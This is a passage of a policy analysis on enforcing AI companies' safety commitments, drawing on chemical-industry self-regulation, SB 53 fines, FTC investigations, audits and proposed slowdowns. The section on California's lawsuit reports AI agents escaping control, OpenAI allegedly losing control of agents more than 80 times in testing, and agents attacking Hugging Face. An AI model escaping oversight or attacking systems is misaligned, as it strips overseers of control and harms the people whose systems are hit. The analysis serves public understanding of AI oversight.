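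Staff could use the same power to defend a safety commitment, though many own shares that would lose value if the company fell behind. Their legal protection is also limited. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed the group of employees who qualify for protection.

Reputation works best at holding a company to its word when customers can see that the company has broken it and care that it did. A business will notice if a chatbot leaks its data but probably won't notice if the developer skips a test for biological weapons. Anthropic has more to lose than its rivals because it has a stronger reputation for safety. But in February it dropped its promise to pause, and it was still able to sell shares to the public nine months later.

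The best evidence that companies will make real sacrifices comes from Anthropic's decision to withhold Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's pauses in work on GPT-6 Astra. These decisions make it hard to argue that safety commitments are only talk, but they set only a lower limit on what the companies will give up. A company that gives up two months of sales may still refuse the years of delay that Anthropic's old policy might have required.

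Restraint can also be in a company's own interest. If criminals had used Mythos Preview to attack banks, Anthropic might have faced lawsuits and lost customers. A long delay would be a more informative test if no law required it and a rival was selling an equally capable model.

### What happened in the chemical industry

Chemical companies tried to regulate themselves after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. In 1989, the main American trade association launched Responsible Care, a program that required its members to adopt codes on pollution, plant safety and other matters. In its first decade, the program did not require outside certification or impose real penalties on members who ignored the codes.

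Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the program in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using government data on toxic releases from about 3,600 facilities between 1987 and 1996. Companies that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to join. Members then reduced pollution more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because a company can benefit from the program's reputation while leaving the work to others.

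Non-members may have copied some of the codes, which would make the comparison understate the program's benefit. But Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later used different methods and also found a poor result for pollution. They estimated that members' plants released about 16% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants between 1988 and 2001.

The same two researchers got a very different result for accidents, estimating that the program had cut them by more than two-thirds. One plausible reason is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and makes the news, while a little extra pollution mostly harms other people. If AI companies behave similarly, they will probably keep promises to protect their model weights more reliably than promises to prevent harms that are hard to trace to them.

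In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied when American industrial facilities kept their promises to find and correct their own environmental violations. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to if they had made the promise under an explicit threat of punishment, perhaps because some only wanted the threat to go away.

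This is mildly encouraging for AI, because a regulator can watch a handful of frontier developers more easily than thousands of chemical plants. But regulators can measure toxic releases by weight, and they have no comparable measure of the risk an AI company creates.

### The penalties so far

By early December 2026, governments had begun to act against AI companies, mostly under laws much older than the safety frameworks.

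| Authority | Law | Position | Possible consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | SB 53 | No publicly known case | Up to $1 million per violation |
| California | Unfair competition and public nuisance | Sued OpenAI on November 16 | Court orders, loss of profits, $2,500 per violation |
| US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Consumer protection | Investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and others | Mainly court or agency orders |
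| European Commission | AI Act | Enforcement powers since August | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million is tiny for these companies. Gallagher reported early in the year that Anthropic's revenue was approaching $20 billion a year. At that rate, Anthropic would take in $1 million in about 26 minutes. Even for a company with annual revenue of $500 million, the threshold for the law's main duties, the fine would be only 0.2% of that revenue.

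Suppose a company could earn an extra $20 million by skipping a test and launching a week earlier, and the state has a 25% chance of finding out and proving it. The expected fine for one violation would be at most $250,000. The fine would have to be $80 million to remove the incentive to skip the test. In practice, a proven violation might cost the company more than the fine, because it could lose customers and face other lawsuits.

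Forlini reports that the Midas Project alleges OpenAI broke the law at least three times in 2026. If California agreed and counted three violations, it could fine OpenAI at most $3 million. The state hasn't publicly endorsed the allegations, and OpenAI disputes them.

The law also defines a serious incident narrowly. The state said the attack on Hugging Face didn't meet the reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). This was probably because SB 53 generally counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, thinks Governor Newsom should not have vetoed an earlier, broader bill. The legislature weakened SB 53 after lobbying by the technology industry, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025).

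Supporters of SB 53 can reply that its main purpose is to produce evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes a bargain in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while the government gets the power to check. On this view, SB 53 is a first step toward better rules, and the size of the fine matters less. But this approach depends on companies disclosing the evidence, and a company with something serious to hide might prefer to pay the $1 million fine.

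### California's suit against OpenAI

California's lawsuit could cost OpenAI much more than a fine under SB 53. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies while assuring the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. It also alleges that the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped in the weeks before they attacked Hugging Face.

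According to the state, OpenAI has admitted to investigators that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that, according to the complaint, the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The state also says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages.

No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone (2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*) that the suit appears to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack, strengthened its safeguards, and engaged constructively with the attorney general's office.

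The complaint's title page doesn't cite SB 53, but the state could rely on that law indirectly, because California's unfair competition law covers business practices that violate other laws.

The state wants $2,500 from each of the two defendants for every proven violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the total would be $400,000. If it counted a million misled customers, the total would be $5 billion. Courts have some freedom in how they count violations. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld a $302 million penalty against Johnson & Johnson that a judge had calculated by counting individual marketing communications. The state also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged violations and change its practices, which could matter more than the penalty.

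The evidence may be the most useful result for an assessor. If the case goes ahead, the state can demand internal documents and question executives under oath. That could establish whether OpenAI followed its policies, which outsiders usually can't determine. But much of this material may stay confidential, especially if OpenAI settles.

### Other investigations and lawsuits

The FTC confirmed on September 30 that it was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic (Associated Press, 2026, *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers*). The day before, technology leaders had signed an accord at the White House promising to regulate themselves (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). In mid-October, an FTC spokesperson confirmed that the agency had subpoenaed both companies. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI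 over safety incidents* repeats an Axios report that the agency wants documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The FTC has not publicly accused either company of breaking the law.

Brinsa (2026) explains in *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* how the FTC could use consumer protection law against a company that breaks its safety promises. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. A company also needs a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it, so it could get into legal trouble for telling business customers that its agents run in "isolated" systems if nobody had checked. The FTC can also act against unfair practices, but it has to show actual or likely harm to consumers, not just general worry about AI.

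The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive practice of this kind. More often, it obtains an order that lasts for many years, and can then seek large fines if the company violates it. Such an order would constrain a company much more than its original promise did.

Brinsa also reports that the FTC plans to request information from METR, which has investigated the Hugging Face attack. This could give regulators much better evidence, but it could also make companies less willing to invite outside reviewers.

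At least eight states had already sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's alleged harm to children and adults, according to Boone. Florida is one of them, and its Attorney General's Office alleges in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* that the company suppressed internal safety warnings. OpenAI replies that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving it.

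In November, four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, filed a complaint against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that the companies have no realistic plan for preventing harm from their models. It also points out Anthropic's warning to investors that a catastrophic AI incident could be too large for the whole insurance industry to cover.

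Lawsuits can do only so much because a company can't pay out more than it owns. If a disaster would do $10 trillion of damage, a company worth $1 trillion has a financial incentive to prevent only a tenth of the expected loss. The legal scholar Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem. It is a strong reason to penalize companies for neglecting precautions against catastrophic risks, without waiting for the harm to occur.

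The European Commission can impose fines that are much more proportionate to the companies' size than California's. It can fine a company up to 3% of its revenue, which for a company with $20 billion in revenue would be $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum. The Commission can also require a company to restrict or withdraw a model. But these powers took effect only in August 2026, so there has been little time to see how the Commission will use them.

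### Audits and standards

Several proposals would make safety promises harder to break. Independent audits would increase the chance of catching a company that breaks its rules, though how much would depend largely on who chooses and pays the auditors.

Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this at several hundred industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat and published the results in 2013. Under the usual system, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded a limit on particle pollution, when the true figure was 59%. For some plants, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and checked some of their work. These auditors were 80% less likely to wrongly report that a plant met the limit, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution.

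AI auditors have to judge many things that are harder to measure than smoke, but governments could use the same method to assign and pay them.

Audits do little good if the rules are too easy to meet. Gallagher therefore wants outsiders to write the standards, as in American accounting. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, a nonprofit with technical expertise, writes the rules for public companies, and a federal regulator oversees it. She also cites Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark's idea of "regulatory markets", in which the government sets the results companies must achieve and licensed private bodies compete to develop ways of achieving them. If AI companies could choose among those bodies, some might compete by being lenient, so the government would have to be willing to revoke licenses.

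Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, has argued against prescriptive standards. According to Gallagher, Ball thinks the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to know the best standards, so technologists should take the lead. On this view, it is arguably a strength that SB 53 leaves the details open. A bad standard could force companies to keep running an outdated test or discourage them from developing a better one. Ball has since joined OpenAI, but others without such a job make the same case. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

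Gallagher accepts that policymakers probably shouldn't write the technical standards, but thinks companies have shown they can't be trusted to write their own. As a compromise, a law could fix the parts that need no new science, such as when a company must publish a report and who chooses its auditor, while an expert body sets the technical thresholds and updates them often. Ball's objection would then apply mainly to the expert body, which could still be too slow or choose the wrong tests.

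### Slowing down together

At the end of November 2026, Amodei proposed legislation that would bind companies much more tightly. It would require frontier companies to assess their risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside their offices. The government could block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

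In the payoff table, the plan would change what every American frontier company could gain by racing. Anthropic would no longer have to guess whether OpenAI would hold back, because the law would require both to do so. But the law wouldn't bind Chinese companies unless other governments adopted similar rules.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture means that an industry gets the government to write rules that serve its own interests. The worry is reasonable, because large companies can afford evaluators and lawyers more easily than new rivals can. Making every company wait equally long would also help the current leaders stay ahead. Exempting small developers would help, though a growing company would still face the full cost once it crossed the limit.

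But a rule can benefit its sponsor and still protect the public. The critics would have a stronger case if they could point to a requirement that did little for safety but a lot to keep out competitors. What Anthropic does when Congress considers a specific bill also matters, because it is easy to endorse principles that may never become law.

Companies could instead agree among themselves to slow down. That could be faster than passing a law, but American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce, so they would probably need the government's permission. They would also need a way to check on each other. Large training runs use huge data centers, which are hard to hide, but inspectors would have more trouble telling whether a data center was training a new model or serving customers. The White House accord in September was voluntary, so it gives each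 company little extra reason to believe the others will hold back.

According to Forlini, Altman has called for federal regulation and for government help with a US-China treaty to slow AI development. A treaty would address the largest gap in Amodei's plan, but each country would have to let the other verify what happens in some of its most valuable data centers.

Binding federal rules face political obstacles too. In March 2026, the White House recommended overriding state AI laws without creating any federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent verification. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and may pass an AI bill, but Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, thinks the White House could be unenthusiastic about it. If the president vetoed a bill, overriding him would take a two-thirds vote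 in each house. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's proposals have also been poorly received outside Anthropic.
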